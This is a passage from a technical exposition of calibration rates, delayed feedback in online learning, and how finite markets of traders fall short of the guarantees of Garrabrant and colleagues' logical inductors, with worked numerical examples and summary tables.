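The usual measure of calibration error is stricter than the fixed number of tests considered so far. It has a separate sharp bin for every forecast value used, and it adds up the absolute biases over all bins. If a forecaster uses m evenly spaced values, rounding to the nearest value adds about T/m to the total error, and chance fluctuations of about √(T/m) in each of the m bins add about √(mT). The two are equal when m is about T^(1/3), and the error then grows like T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 days, ignoring constants, that means 22 values and an error of 464.

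If a fixed tolerance ε in every bin is acceptable, the number of bins can stay fixed. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best general rate for the average error of randomised forecasts is then 1/√T, or √T in total.

For the strict measure, T^(2/3) was the best known rate for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues improved it slightly in 2025. In their method, the forecaster makes small errors to cancel old ones. Suppose sentences with a forecast of 40% have come out true too often, and the forecaster knows that today's sentence has a probability of 38%. Forecasting 40% anyway reduces the bias of the 40% forecasts. They analyze this as a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The fewer signs the second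 player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error.

Dagan and colleagues improved the exponent but did not work out by how much. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a better strategy for the game and obtained the first explicit figure, T^0.6629. Over a million days, this is about 5% less than T^(2/3), ignoring constants. Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that also improves on T^(2/3), by an unspecified amount. The best exponent is still unknown, but no forecaster can guarantee a rate below T^0.5439.

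Multicalibration requires calibration within each of several groups of days at once. A group may depend on the sentence and on the forecast, as a trader's order can. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three groups are enough to make T^(2/3) the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. In the proof, every sentence comes with its true probability, so the forecaster could repeat it. The three groups are the days on which the forecast is clearly above the true probability, clearly below it, and close to it. A forecaster that often shifts its forecasts to cancel old errors builds up a bias in one of the first two groups, because all the shifts within each of those groups have the same sign. If it mostly repeats the true probability, the chance fluctuations in the third group add up to about T^(2/3).

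If the groups depend only on the sentences and their number stays fixed, they don't change the rate. The forecaster can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of groups, so four groups need at most 16. Once the number of groups grows with T, even as slowly as the cube of ln T, the rate is again T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Known algorithms achieve this for G groups with an extra factor of √(ln G), which stays small even when there are many groups.

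Smooth calibration replaces sharp bins with every weighting function of the price whose slope is at most a fixed bound. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) shows that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomising, using only the last R days for some fixed R and forecasts from a finite grid. The best achievable error over T days grows as √T, because *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves a lower bound that matches a 2024 algorithm. The previous lower bound was T^(1/3).

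| Requirement | Best known rate | Lower bound | Over a million days, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| Sharp calibration | T^0.6629 | T^0.5439 | between 1,800 and 9,500 |
| Sharp calibration in three groups that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3), up to logarithms | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

### Choosing tests for a decision

Many users of the prices don't need calibration in every bin. Suppose a mathematician spends a week looking for a proof whenever a conjecture's price is above 60 cents. Noarov and colleagues show that one test for each possible action is enough for such a user, here one for prices above 60 cents and one for the rest. If the prices have little bias on both sets of days, then on the days when the mathematician searched, not searching would have been little better on average, and on the other days, searching would have been little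 better on average.

The saving is greater when a decision depends on many sentences at once. With ten sentences and ten price levels for each, full calibration would need ten billion bins, one for each combination of prices. A person who uses those prices to choose among five actions needs only five tests for each sentence, or 50 tests and 100 traders in total.

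## What changes when sentences are settled late or never?

The limits on profit and bias that grow with √T assume that everyone learns each truth value before the next day's trading. Many proofs take much longer, and some sentences are never settled.

Settling sentences late or never does not affect the clearing price, at which the traders gain nothing as a group in either case. It does affect budgets and wealth, because what a trader has left depends on which of its earlier bets it won.

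### Valuing open trades

Until the deductive process settles a sentence, Budgeter has to allow for every plausible world. For a world W, let V_W be the trader's profit so far if W is the real world, and let L_W(p) be what today's order would lose in W at price p. Budgeter divides the order by the largest value of

max(1, L_W(p) / (b + V_W))

over all plausible worlds. No trader can then fall more than b dollars behind in any world that is still plausible.

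Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought two shares of φ at 40 cents each. If φ is false, it will have 20 cents left. If it now orders two more shares of φ at 50 cents each, it could lose another dollar if φ is false, so Budgeter cuts the order to 0.4 shares. If it instead orders two shares of "not φ" at 50 cents each, Budgeter leaves the order unchanged, even though it also costs a dollar. If φ is false, the new shares make $1, which more than covers the 80 cents lost on the old ones. If φ is true, the new shares lose $1 but the old ones make $1.20. The trader ends up 20 cents ahead in either case.

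The profit cap still holds, because its proof applies to each plausible world separately. However, the cap covers only the trades that Budgeter allows, and these may be very few when sentences are proved late.

### A delay of 100 days

Suppose every day's sentence is true, the price stays at 50 cents, and each proof arrives 100 days after the trade. A trader has a budget of $1 and a strategy of buying one share a day. After two days it holds two open shares, and in the world where both sentences are false it has nothing left. It can't trade again until the first proof arrives, so for 98 days it does nothing to correct the price.

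The trader's behavior from day 101 depends on the version of Budgeter. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, it never trades again. Under the more lenient rule, it can reinvest its winnings, so it buys 4 shares in the second hundred days and 8 in the third, and the number keeps doubling every hundred days. It misses 474 of the first 600 days and trades every day from day 601.

With same-day settlement, this trader could buy every day on a budget of $1. With the delay, it can have 100 open shares, together worth −$50 in the worst plausible world, so it needs more than $50. If the delay is known, the market can give all 100 traders a budget of $51. The cap then rises from $99 to $5,049, and the mistake of 50 cents a day can last for 10,098 days instead of 198. If the delay isn't known and the market enters each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the first copy with enough money is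 the one with $64, whose cap is about $1.37 million.

No budget is large enough if the delays keep growing. In their proof that prices of theorems tend to 1, Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a trader that buys one share when the price is too low, then waits until that share is worth a dollar in every plausible world before buying another. It never risks more than a dollar. In a market of 100 traders with budgets of $1, it can make at most 198 purchases that each earn 50 cents. But this does not limit how long the purchases take to settle. If each proof takes ten times as long as the one before, 198 of them take about 10¹⁹⁸ days.

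### Profit without settlement

Some traders don't have to wait for their sentences to be settled. Take the earlier trader that bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, and suppose its budget is $6. Its profit in each world is as follows.

| World | Before "φ or ψ" is proved | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $15 | $15 |
| Only φ true | $5 | $5 |
| Only ψ true | $5 | $5 |
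| Neither true | −$5 | no longer plausible |

Before the proof, Budgeter has to count the trader as having only $1 left. The proof removes the last row, so the trader now has at least $11, although both sentences are still undecided. Buying more pairs at these prices can no longer lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter doesn't restrict those purchases.

The profit cap limits how long such prices can last. Let p and q be the prices of φ and ψ, and suppose a trader on a list of 100 waits for the proof and then orders 10(1 − p − q) shares of each sentence every day, kept between zero and one. Whenever the two prices add up to 90 cents or less, it buys one share of each and gains at least 10 cents in every plausible world. With budgets of $1, this can happen on at most 990 days, even if nobody ever proves or refutes φ or ψ.

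A trader can also close its position by selling its shares. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to show that the price of every sentence converges, including sentences that the axioms leave open. If the price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. For a finite market, take a trader that holds at most one share. It buys only at 41 cents or less and has bought the full share by the time the price falls to 40. It then sells only at 59 cents or more and has sold everything by the time the price reaches 60. Each full swing earns it at least 18 cents in all worlds, so under the same cap of $99 the price can rise from 40 to 60 cents at most 550 times.

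### Why the √T bound fails

The Prod rule makes each order proportional to the trader's wealth. While trades are open, that wealth differs between plausible worlds, so in general no single price balances the orders in every world.

No pricing rule can preserve the bound when sentences are settled late. Suppose 10,000 sentences, one a day, all have the same truth value, which becomes known only at the end. Each day, one trader buys a share at price p_t and another sells one. If the sentences are true, the buyer gains the sum of 1 − p_t, and if they are false, the seller gains the sum of p_t. The two sums add up to $10,000, so in one of the two cases a trader makes at least $5,000. With same-day settlement, the limit for two traders would be $167.

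For a fixed delay, a weaker bound is still possible. Suppose each truth value arrives in time for the trading k days later, so that k = 1 is same-day settlement. Give every trader k accounts and let it use them in turn. By the time an account comes up again, its last trade has been settled, so its wealth is known. The market then amounts to k separate markets, each with T/k days and no delay. Adding up their profit limits gives

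k · 2√((T/k) ln N) = 2√(kT ln N),

provided that T/k is at least 4 ln N. For 100 traders and 10,000 days, a delay of k = 100 raises the limit from $429 to $4,292, or 43 cents a day. It takes a million days to bring this down to 4.3 cents a day, which the market without delay reaches after 10,000.

### Expert advice with delayed outcomes

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that splitting the sequence in this way minimises the worst-case regret. If an algorithm has regret at most f(T) without delay, then k copies of it, used in turn, have regret at most k·f(T/k). A learner can't do better in general, because the outcomes may change only every k days. The learner then has to make all its forecasts for a block before it learns anything about that block, so it plays the original game for T/k rounds with every loss multiplied by k.

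The effect is worse for losses whose regret doesn't grow with time. The bound for absolute loss is multiplied by √k, while the ln N bound for logarithmic loss is multiplied by k.

| Delay k | Profit limit | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $429 | 152 | 4.6 |
| 10 days | $1,357 | 480 | 46 |
| 100 days | $4,292 | 1,517 | 461 |

All rows are for 100 traders or experts and 10,000 days.

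When delays vary, the learner can't rotate through a fixed number of copies. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, let the learner use any copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, and start a new one if all are waiting. The number of copies is then one more than the largest number of outcomes pending at once, and it replaces k in the bound. They also found that delay is much less harmful if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because it adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. We can't assume this independence for mathematical sentences, because one hard-to-prove fact may decide thousands of them.

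A few slow proofs can make the method of separate copies inefficient. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sentences, 100 in a row take 1,000 days each to settle and the rest are settled immediately. The learner then needs 101 copies, and its regret bound is about ten times what it would be without delay. Most of the time the learner has plenty of information, but it is split among copies that don't share it. A 2015 algorithm by Quanrud and Khashabi avoids this split and has regret of order √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. Here D is 100,000, so the bound is about 3.3 times the one without delay, ignoring constants.

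Logarithmic rates are possible despite delays for losses with enough curvature, such as squared loss. For one broad class of these losses, the bound in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) grows like ln T times the longest delay, or like √D if that is smaller. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) replaces the longest delay with the largest number of outcomes pending at once. If one sentence takes 5,000 days to settle and all the others are settled immediately, the factor falls from 5,000 to 1. The algorithm also doesn't require the type of loss to be specified in advance.

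Part of that algorithm is a delayed version of the Prod rule. For each pending outcome, the rule sets aside a portion of the weights that produced the forecast and leaves the rest available for new forecasts. When the outcome arrives, the rule updates the portion it set aside rather than the current weights. This should carry over to the market, because the update requires the weighted gains to sum to zero, as they do at a clearing price. The profit limit would then grow like √((T + D) ln N).

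None of these bounds helps if a fixed share of the sentences is never settled. If one in ten is never settled, 1,000 copies are stuck after 10,000 days, and D grows in proportion to T². The regret bounds then grow in proportion to T, which is no better than having no guarantee. If only fifty sentences in total were undecidable, they would add at most 50 a day to D, and the bound would still be of order √T.

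### Clusters and gamblers

Garrabrant and colleagues consider clusters of sentences whose truth values depend on very late digits of π, and the delays in settling them grow as fast as the sequence itself. A forecaster that sensibly gives every sentence 50% looks badly calibrated most of the time, because all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together. We would usually allow for such correlations by checking the forecaster's conditional probabilities, given how the earlier sentences turned out. But the nth sentence has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories, and we can learn little about the sentence's own probability by combining that many slightly wrong conditional probabilities.

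Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study the same structure with expert advice, using fair coins instead of digits. The forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and see each coin only after their last prediction about it. One expert always says 50%. Two others are gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other of tails.

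Suppose the fourth coin, with its 1,000 predictions, comes up heads. After 1,111 predictions the first gambler has a squared loss of at most 111, even if it was wrong about every earlier coin. The expert that says 50% has a loss of about 278, so its regret is at least 167, or 15% of the largest possible loss, although no forecaster could have predicted better without knowing how the coins would land. If outcomes arrived without delay, the Aggregating Algorithm would keep the regret against these three experts below 1.

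No learner can avoid this problem. If its average forecast for a coin is 50% or less, heads gives it a large regret against the first gambler, and if the average is 50% or more, tails gives it a large regret against the second. Since the coins are fair, this happens infinitely often, so the learner's average regret can't go to zero. Giving later predictions less weight, so that every cluster counts about equally, would fix this example. But the same weights fail if the clusters grow faster, and nobody can choose the right weights without knowing how fast the clusters grow.

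In a market, budgets limit how much gamblers can bet. If a cluster contains 1,000 sentences, each priced at 50 cents, a trader with a dollar can buy only two shares before the digit is known. It therefore can't bet more on a large cluster than on a small one unless it has won money in the meantime. The 100-day example showed the drawback of this limit, since Budgeter can't distinguish a gambler from a trader that has found a real mistake.

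Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree, and where each prediction was made after the outcome of the last one compared was known. A forecaster who gambles on a coin toss is therefore scored on that toss only once. If some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities for a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on it converge to that forecaster's. There is no such guarantee if the best forecaster is good but doesn't give the true probabilities. They write that to call their bounds on convergence time "weak" is "an understatement". They also see no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1, whereas a market can enforce this with a single trader.

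### Unbiasedness From Feedback

Logical inductors have a similar guarantee for sparse sequences. Because of clusters, Recurring Unbiasedness only ensures that the average bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Under a further condition, the Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem ensures that the average bias converges to zero.

The sentences and weights must meet the same requirements as for Recurring Unbiasedness. The new condition is that there are days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < ... with these properties:

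- The weight is zero on every other day.
- f(n) is greater than n, and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n).
- A program can work out the truth value of the sentence for day f(n) in at most a constant times f(n + 1) steps.

The last property means, roughly, that there is time to check each selected sentence before the next one comes up. If checking the sentence for day m takes a number of steps proportional to m, every day from the second onwards can be selected. If it takes m² steps, each selected day must be about the square of the one before, as with days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296.

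A finite market can give a numerical version of this guarantee. Suppose every trader waits until its last trade has been settled before it trades again. The Prod rule then works unchanged, because the market uses a trader's wealth only on days when that trader places an order. The limit on a trader's profit depends on how many trades it makes, not on how long it waits between them. For four calibration tests, the limit on total bias after 400 cases is again 58, but with a delay of 100 days, collecting those cases takes about 40,000 days.

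For the sentences that take m² steps, the wait is too long to be practical. With four tests, the limit is uninformative until a test has had nine cases, and in the example above, the number of the ninth selected day has 155 digits.

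## Which guarantees of a full logical inductor are lost?

A market that only has to withstand a list of N efficiently computable traders is not a logical inductor, because some efficiently computable trader outside the list can always exploit it. The simplest proof uses sentences that no trader on the list trades.

### Tautologies that nobody trades

MarketMaker prices a sentence at 0 on any day when the combined trader places no order for it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed MarketMaker this way so that each day's prices fit in a finite list. But some sentences priced at 0 are propositional tautologies, such as "0=0 or not 0=0", which are true because of their form alone.

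Suppose a newcomer wants to trade against a market with N listed traders. Each day it does the following.

1. It runs all N programs and notes every sentence that appears in their orders. It can do this before the market sets any price, because a trader's strategy names its sentences in advance and only the amounts depend on prices.
2. It takes "0=0 or not 0=0" and puts "not not" in front of it once, twice, three times and so on, until it reaches a version that isn't among the noted sentences.
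3. It buys one share of that version at a price of 0.

If eight traders each trade 1,000 sentences that day, the newcomer has to try at most 8,001 versions. Running N polynomial-time programs takes polynomial time, so the newcomer is efficiently computable. Every plausible world is consistent with propositional logic, so each share is worth a dollar in all of them, even before the deductive process has proved anything. After t days the newcomer has spent nothing and owns shares worth t dollars.

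If we add the new trader to the list, the same argument applies to the resulting N + 1 traders. It doesn't apply to the full algorithm, which eventually adds every efficiently computable trader. No single polynomial bounds the running times of all those traders, so no efficient new trader can keep running all of them.

### Better default prices are not enough

We can show that no default rule for pricing untraded sentences stops newcomers from profiting, as long as a program can compute the prices in polynomial time. With a default price of 50 cents, the newcomer would still gain 50 cents a day. If the market stripped away double negations before looking up a price, the newcomer could look for tautologies of another form.

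Let χ_t again be the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day t is below 50 cents. The earlier trader that bought χ_t below 50 cents and sold it otherwise broke the rules because its order jumped at 50 cents. A newcomer with enough time to run the market's program can compute the price of χ_t in advance and work out whether χ_t is true. It then submits an order to buy one share if χ_t is true, or to sell one if it is false, whatever the price turns out to be. The rules allow this order because it is constant in the price and therefore continuous.

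As before, the winning side gains at least 50 cents at any price. Until the deductive process settles χ_t, the trade may still lose up to 50 cents in some plausible worlds. The newcomer therefore waits for each trade to be settled before making the next. Its net worth never falls below −$0.50 and rises by at least 50 cents with every settled trade.

The argument depends on a few conditions.

- The axioms must be consistent and strong enough to describe computations. Then χ_t can be written down, and the axioms prove whatever price the market's program produces, so they settle χ_t.
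- The deductive process must eventually prove every theorem of those axioms.
- The newcomer must be able to tell cheaply when a trade has been settled. It can borrow a device from Garrabrant and colleagues, who let a trader spend at most t steps on each check on day t and treat a sentence as open until some check succeeds. The trader may notice a proof late, but it always notices in the end.
- The market must not already be running the newcomer. If it were, the market's program would have to wait for the newcomer's, which would be waiting for the market's.

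So no market with polynomial-time prices is a logical inductor. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the choice of polynomial time for traders "not crucial to the definition", and one could ask for protection only against traders with, say, quadratic running time. But whatever the limit, a permitted trader that has time to run the market's program and place an order can exploit the market, so a logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it is safe from.

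The tautology argument works even if the finite market's prices take very long to compute, but it depends on how MarketMaker prices untraded sentences. The second argument works for any default prices on those sentences, but only if the market's prices can be computed quickly.

### A listed trader secures its own pattern

Most of the proofs in *Logical Induction* describe a trader that would exploit the market if a desirable property failed. If that trader is on a finite list, the property still holds, because no listed trader can exploit the market with budgets of every size. Whether a theorem still holds therefore depends on how many traders its proof needs.

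The figures below are for exact clearing prices, equal weights and budgets of $1. Under these conditions, no listed trader can gain more than N − 1 dollars in any plausible world.

The proof of convergence, the theorem that every price settles down to a limit, uses the trader from the previous section that buys low and sells high. If it buys at about a and sells at about b, it gains b − a on each full swing, so the price can make at most about

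(N − 1)/(b − a)

full swings from a to b. For eight traders, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, this is 35.

Smaller oscillations can continue forever. Suppose another trader orders 0.45 − p shares of the same sentence on odd days and 0.55 − p on even days. The price then alternates between 45 and 55 cents without anyone buying or selling, and the trader that waits for 40 and 60 cents never trades. Catching every oscillation of 10 cents or more takes 20 traders, one for each 5-cent interval between 0 and a dollar, because any 10-cent swing completely crosses at least one of them. Catching smaller oscillations takes more traders, as does covering each additional sentence.

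A finite list of traders can still guarantee that the price of every sentence converges, because one trader can carry out many strategies. Each combination of a sentence and two rational prices a < b gives a strategy that buys the sentence below a and sells it above b. These strategies can be numbered, and a single trader, called a bundle here, can run the first t of them on day t, with a stake of ½ on the first, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on. No strategy can lose more than a dollar per unit of stake, so the bundle never loses more than a dollar in total. If any price keeps swinging, one strategy's profit grows without limit, and so does the bundle's. TradingFirm combines its traders in the same way, but the bundle runs in polynomial time because its strategies are all short formulas of one type.

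The guarantee becomes weak for strategies late in the numbering. With eight traders and a gap of 20 cents, it limits the sentence of the first strategy in the bundle to 75 swings and that of the twentieth to about 42 million.

### Coherent limits

Limit coherence means that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Gaifman proved in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this. Every provable sentence must have a limiting price of 1, every refutable sentence must have a limiting price of 0, and if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" must equal the sum of their limiting prices.

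For each possible violation, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that makes the same profitable trade every day, starting on a fixed day after the relevant proof has appeared and the prices have almost converged. A bundle can't have those starting days built in for all sentences, but it can start trading on each sentence once it has found the proof.

Once a sentence has been proved, a strategy that buys one share of it a day cannot lose, because each share is worth a dollar and never costs more. If such a strategy is on a list of eight traders, a proved sentence costs 90 cents or less on at most 70 days. Selling refuted sentences works in the same way. For the third condition, a strategy can wait for the proof that φ and ψ exclude each other and then make the earlier trade, buying x shares of "φ or ψ" and selling x shares each of φ and ψ. If x is the price of φ plus the price of ψ minus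 the price of "φ or ψ", the strategy gains x² dollars a day in every plausible world. When x is negative, the purchases and sales are reversed. None of these strategies loses, so one more bundle can run them for all sentences at once.

### Sentences that are never settled

The Non-Dogmatism theorem says that a logical inductor doesn't become certain of anything the axioms leave open. Its limiting price for φ is above 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and below 1 unless they prove it. To show that the limit is above 0, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader spends at most a dollar in total. If the price tended to 0, it would keep accumulating shares, and its wealth would grow without bound in plausible worlds where φ is true.

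In a finite market, the profit cap gives an explicit lower bound on the price of φ. Suppose a listed trader reserves its dollar for φ and spends it only at prices below 1/N. If it spent the whole dollar, it would own more than N shares, and in a plausible world where φ is true its profit would exceed N − 1 dollars, which the cap rules out. The trader therefore always has money left. If it is set to spend everything once the price drops slightly below 1/N, the price never drops that far while φ remains unrefuted.

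With eight traders, the price of φ therefore stays above about 12.5 cents. The trader can't hold it higher if the other seven bet everything against φ. At 12.5 cents, the trader's dollar buys eight shares, and seven sellers with a dollar each can cover the possible losses on exactly eight.

A trader can use one dollar to keep the prices of infinitely many sentences from falling too low, if the sentences can all be true together. ZFC, the standard system for set theory, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose ZFC is consistent and a listed trader spends its dollar whenever the sentence "the first k axioms are all true", for some k that it has reached, costs less than 1/N. All its shares pay out in the same worlds, so the previous argument applies without change. In a market of eight traders, the price of each of these sentences stays above about 12.5 cents from the day the trader starts to follow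 it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices for such a sequence stay above some positive constant, but they don't say how large it is.

A bundle extends non-dogmatism to all sentences by reserving 50 cents to buy the first, 25 cents to buy the second, and so on. Once the bundle trades the kth sentence, its price stays above about 1/(2ᵏN) as long as the sentence isn't refuted. A logical inductor has similar lower bounds, which depend on the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Keeping prices away from 1 requires a second bundle that sells sentences.

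The finite market's lower bounds hold on every day the trader is active, which is more than the logical induction criterion requires. A logical inductor can set every price to 0 on its 23rd day and still satisfy the criterion, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met.

Dominance of the universal semimeasure is a stronger theorem about open questions. The universal semimeasure, from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, weights each string of bits by summing over all programs whose output begins with that string, with shorter programs counting for more. If the language includes symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... for bits whose values the axioms don't constrain, a logical inductor's limiting price for the claim that the first bits match a given string is at least a fixed positive constant times that string's weight. The prices can therefore serve as a general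 method of predicting data.

A finite list of traders can secure at least a weaker version of this guarantee. A trader that reserves its dollar for bets on one program's output keeps the probability of every initial stretch of that output above about 1/N, just as with the axioms of ZFC. A bundle does the same for every program, with a bound of about 1/(2ᵏN) for the kth. But each bound comes from a single program, whereas the semimeasure adds programs up, so a string that many programs print can have much more weight than any one of them gives it.

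### Patterns that must be priced on time

With a few bundles on its list, a finite market has convergent and coherent prices that never become dogmatic. These guarantees all concern the eventual price of a fixed sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that prices can have sensible limits but be useless beforehand. For example, a reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0 until somebody proves it. Logical induction is distinctive because it prices the nth sentence of a pattern well by day n, and a finite list does not guarantee this.

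The basic theorem of this kind is provability induction, the earlier result about theorems that are easy to write down but slow to prove. In one example from *Logical Induction*, a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms can't prove this in general, but one can prove it for each input n by running the program. A logical inductor learns to give the claim about input n a high price by day n, long before the program finishes.

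Provability induction fails for some patterns in the finite market. An efficient program can generate the sequence of tautologies that the newcomer buys, and the market prices each of them at 0 on the day the newcomer buys it. Provability induction also fails for some pattern in every other market with polynomial-time prices. If χ_t is true on infinitely many days, an efficient program can pick out those days, and the χ_t on those days are theorems priced below 50 cents. Otherwise, χ_t is false from some day on, and the market keeps pricing refutable sentences at 50 cents or more.

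For a single pattern, it is enough to include the trader described earlier, which buys one underpriced theorem at a time and waits for its proof. If this trader buys at 90 cents or less, it can buy at most 70 times in a market of eight traders, so the price of the nth sentence on day n eventually stays above 90 cents.

A bundle can cover many efficient patterns but not all of them, because some exceed whatever time limit it uses. For example, on day t it could run the first t programs for t² steps each and buy the theorems they seem to be producing, giving up on a program as soon as one of its sentences turns out to be false. This covers every sequence that a program can generate within that time, but not a sequence that requires t³ steps on day t.

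Garrabrant and colleagues compare a pattern of true but unproved claims to the mathematician Ramanujan, who often stated results without proofs, and the market to his colleague Hardy, who checked them and gradually came to trust him. The finite market can learn only the patterns its traders cover, which may not include faster versions of a pattern it has already learned. A logical inductor that prices the nth theorem of a sequence correctly by day n also learns to price theorem 2n or theorem n² correctly by then, because these faster sequences can also be computed efficiently. In the finite market, each faster version needs its own trader or a place in a bundle.

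### Patterns that look random

A logical inductor also learns frequencies. If the digits of π in some hard-to-compute positions look random to every efficient test, the inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%. The proof uses a trader that buys when the price is clearly below the true frequency and never holds more than one open share in total. A similar trader sells when the price is too high.

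These two traders are enough for one sequence and a fixed margin of error. They also need a much weaker assumption about the digits. The theorem requires 7s to make up 10% of every selection that an efficient rule can make, including rules that look at the prices, while the finite market requires this only of the days when its two traders trade.

The profit cap can still take a long time to have any effect. Suppose a share costs 9 cents and pays $1 one time in ten, so a buyer earns only a cent a share on average. If the digits behave like independent draws, a buyer with a budget of $1 has a nearly 80% chance of losing it all before this advantage shows. A budget of $20 reduces that chance to less than 1%. If all eight traders have budgets of $20, the cap is $140, and the market may keep charging 9 cents for about 14,000 purchases.

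This theorem covers efficiently computable sequences of theorems as the special case where the frequency is 100%. So the example of the untraded tautologies also shows that no finite list of traders guarantees the theorem's conclusion for all sequences.

### Beliefs about the market's own prices

Introspection means, roughly, that a logical inductor accurately prices sentences about its own current prices. Let ψ be the sentence "today's price of φ is above 70 cents". If φ costs 90 cents and nobody trades ψ, the finite market prices ψ at 0, even though ψ is plainly true.

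A listed trader can correct this for one sequence of sentences and one threshold. It buys ψ when the price of φ is above 70 cents and sells ψ when the price of φ is below 70 cents. Its order shrinks to zero as that price approaches 70 cents. The trader is therefore always on the winning side, although the deductive process may take a long time to confirm what the market's prices were.

Self-trust means, roughly, that a logical inductor's current probability for φ is at least 80% conditional on its later probability for φ being above 80%. Suppose a market violates this by pricing "tomorrow's price of φ is above 80 cents" at 50 cents and "φ is true and tomorrow's price of φ is above 80 cents" at 30 cents, which implies a conditional probability of only 60%. A trader can buy one share of the second sentence, sell 0.8 shares of the first, and keep 10 cents. If tomorrow's price is above 80 cents,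 the share it bought is equivalent to a share of φ, which it can sell for more than the 80 cents it owes. If not, both positions are worthless, so the trader keeps at least 10 cents in either case.

Whether this trader sells φ tomorrow depends on a sharp threshold, so its order isn't continuous. The theorem replaces "above 80 cents" with a fuzzy threshold. The sharp version would be false anyway for sentences such as "tomorrow's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", which must be false if tomorrow's price is 50 cents or more. With fuzzy thresholds, one trader can secure self-trust for a given sequence of sentences, level and delay, but a market with finitely many traders doesn't guarantee it in general.

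Conditional probabilities also need extra traders. Dividing a logical inductor's price for "φ and ψ" by its price for ψ, for every φ, gives another logical inductor with ψ as an additional axiom. To bet on φ at the conditional price c, a trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell c shares of ψ. The sale exactly pays for the purchase, and the trader owes nothing if ψ is false. Every efficient trader that could exploit the conditional prices therefore has an efficient counterpart in the original market. A finite list of traders contains these counterparts only if somebody adds them, which doubles its length for each ψ.

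| Guarantee | A trader that enforces it | What a finite list can secure |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Buys low and sells high | All sentences, with one bundle |
| Limit coherence | Buys proved sentences, sells refuted ones and corrects sums | All sentences, with one more bundle |
| Non-Dogmatism | Spends a fixed sum as the price nears 0 or 1 | All sentences, with two bundles |
| Dominance of the universal semimeasure | Reserves money for the output of programs | At least a weaker bound, one program at a time |
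| Provability induction | Buys one cheap theorem after another | Listed sequences, or all within a fixed time limit |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | Buys below the frequency and sells above it | Listed sequences |
| Introspection | Bets on today's price while watching it | Listed sequences and thresholds |
| Self-trust | Bets on φ now and sells it later at a higher price | Listed sequences, levels and delays |

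Calibration and unbiasedness also depend on the list, as the fixed families of tests showed.

### Sums of traders

If two traders are efficiently computable, so is a trader that places both their orders, so this combined trader can't exploit a logical inductor. It may still be able to exploit a finite market that guards against the two original traders, because its losses may be bounded even when neither of theirs are.

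For example, one sentence is traded each day, every sentence is true and is settled the day it is traded, and the price is always 50 cents. The days fall into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. Trader A buys two shares a day in odd-numbered blocks and sells one share a day in even-numbered blocks. Trader B does the same with odd and even swapped. Together they buy a net one share every day.

| End of day | A's profit | B's profit | Sum |
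|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 | −$1 | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| 21 | $15 | −$4.50 | $10.50 |
| 85 | −$17 | $59.50 | $42.50 |
| 341 | $239 | −$68.50 | $170.50 |

The losses of A and B both grow without limit, so neither exploits the market. But a trader that makes both their trades gains 50 cents every day.

These prices can occur even in a market that enters a copy of every trader with each of the budgets $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on. Suppose the list contains A, B and three more traders, who always take the other side of the combined order from A's and B's copies and split it equally. Then 50 cents is a clearing price every day. The three never lose enough to be driven out. Each time A or B falls further behind than before, Budgeter stops more of that trader's copies. The copies that survive a loss of d dollars have at most 1/d² of the trader's original weight, and the profit that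 follows is only about 15d dollars, so the later winnings count for less and less in the market's accounts. Each of the three is furthest behind on day 5, by about 83 cents, so even their copies with $1 budgets keep trading.

Adding the sum of A and B to the list as a separate trader would solve the problem for this pair. Doing this for every pair in a list of 100 traders would add 4,950 entries and make a profit cap proportional to the list's length about 50 times larger. The list still wouldn't include a trader that places A's orders twice and B's once.

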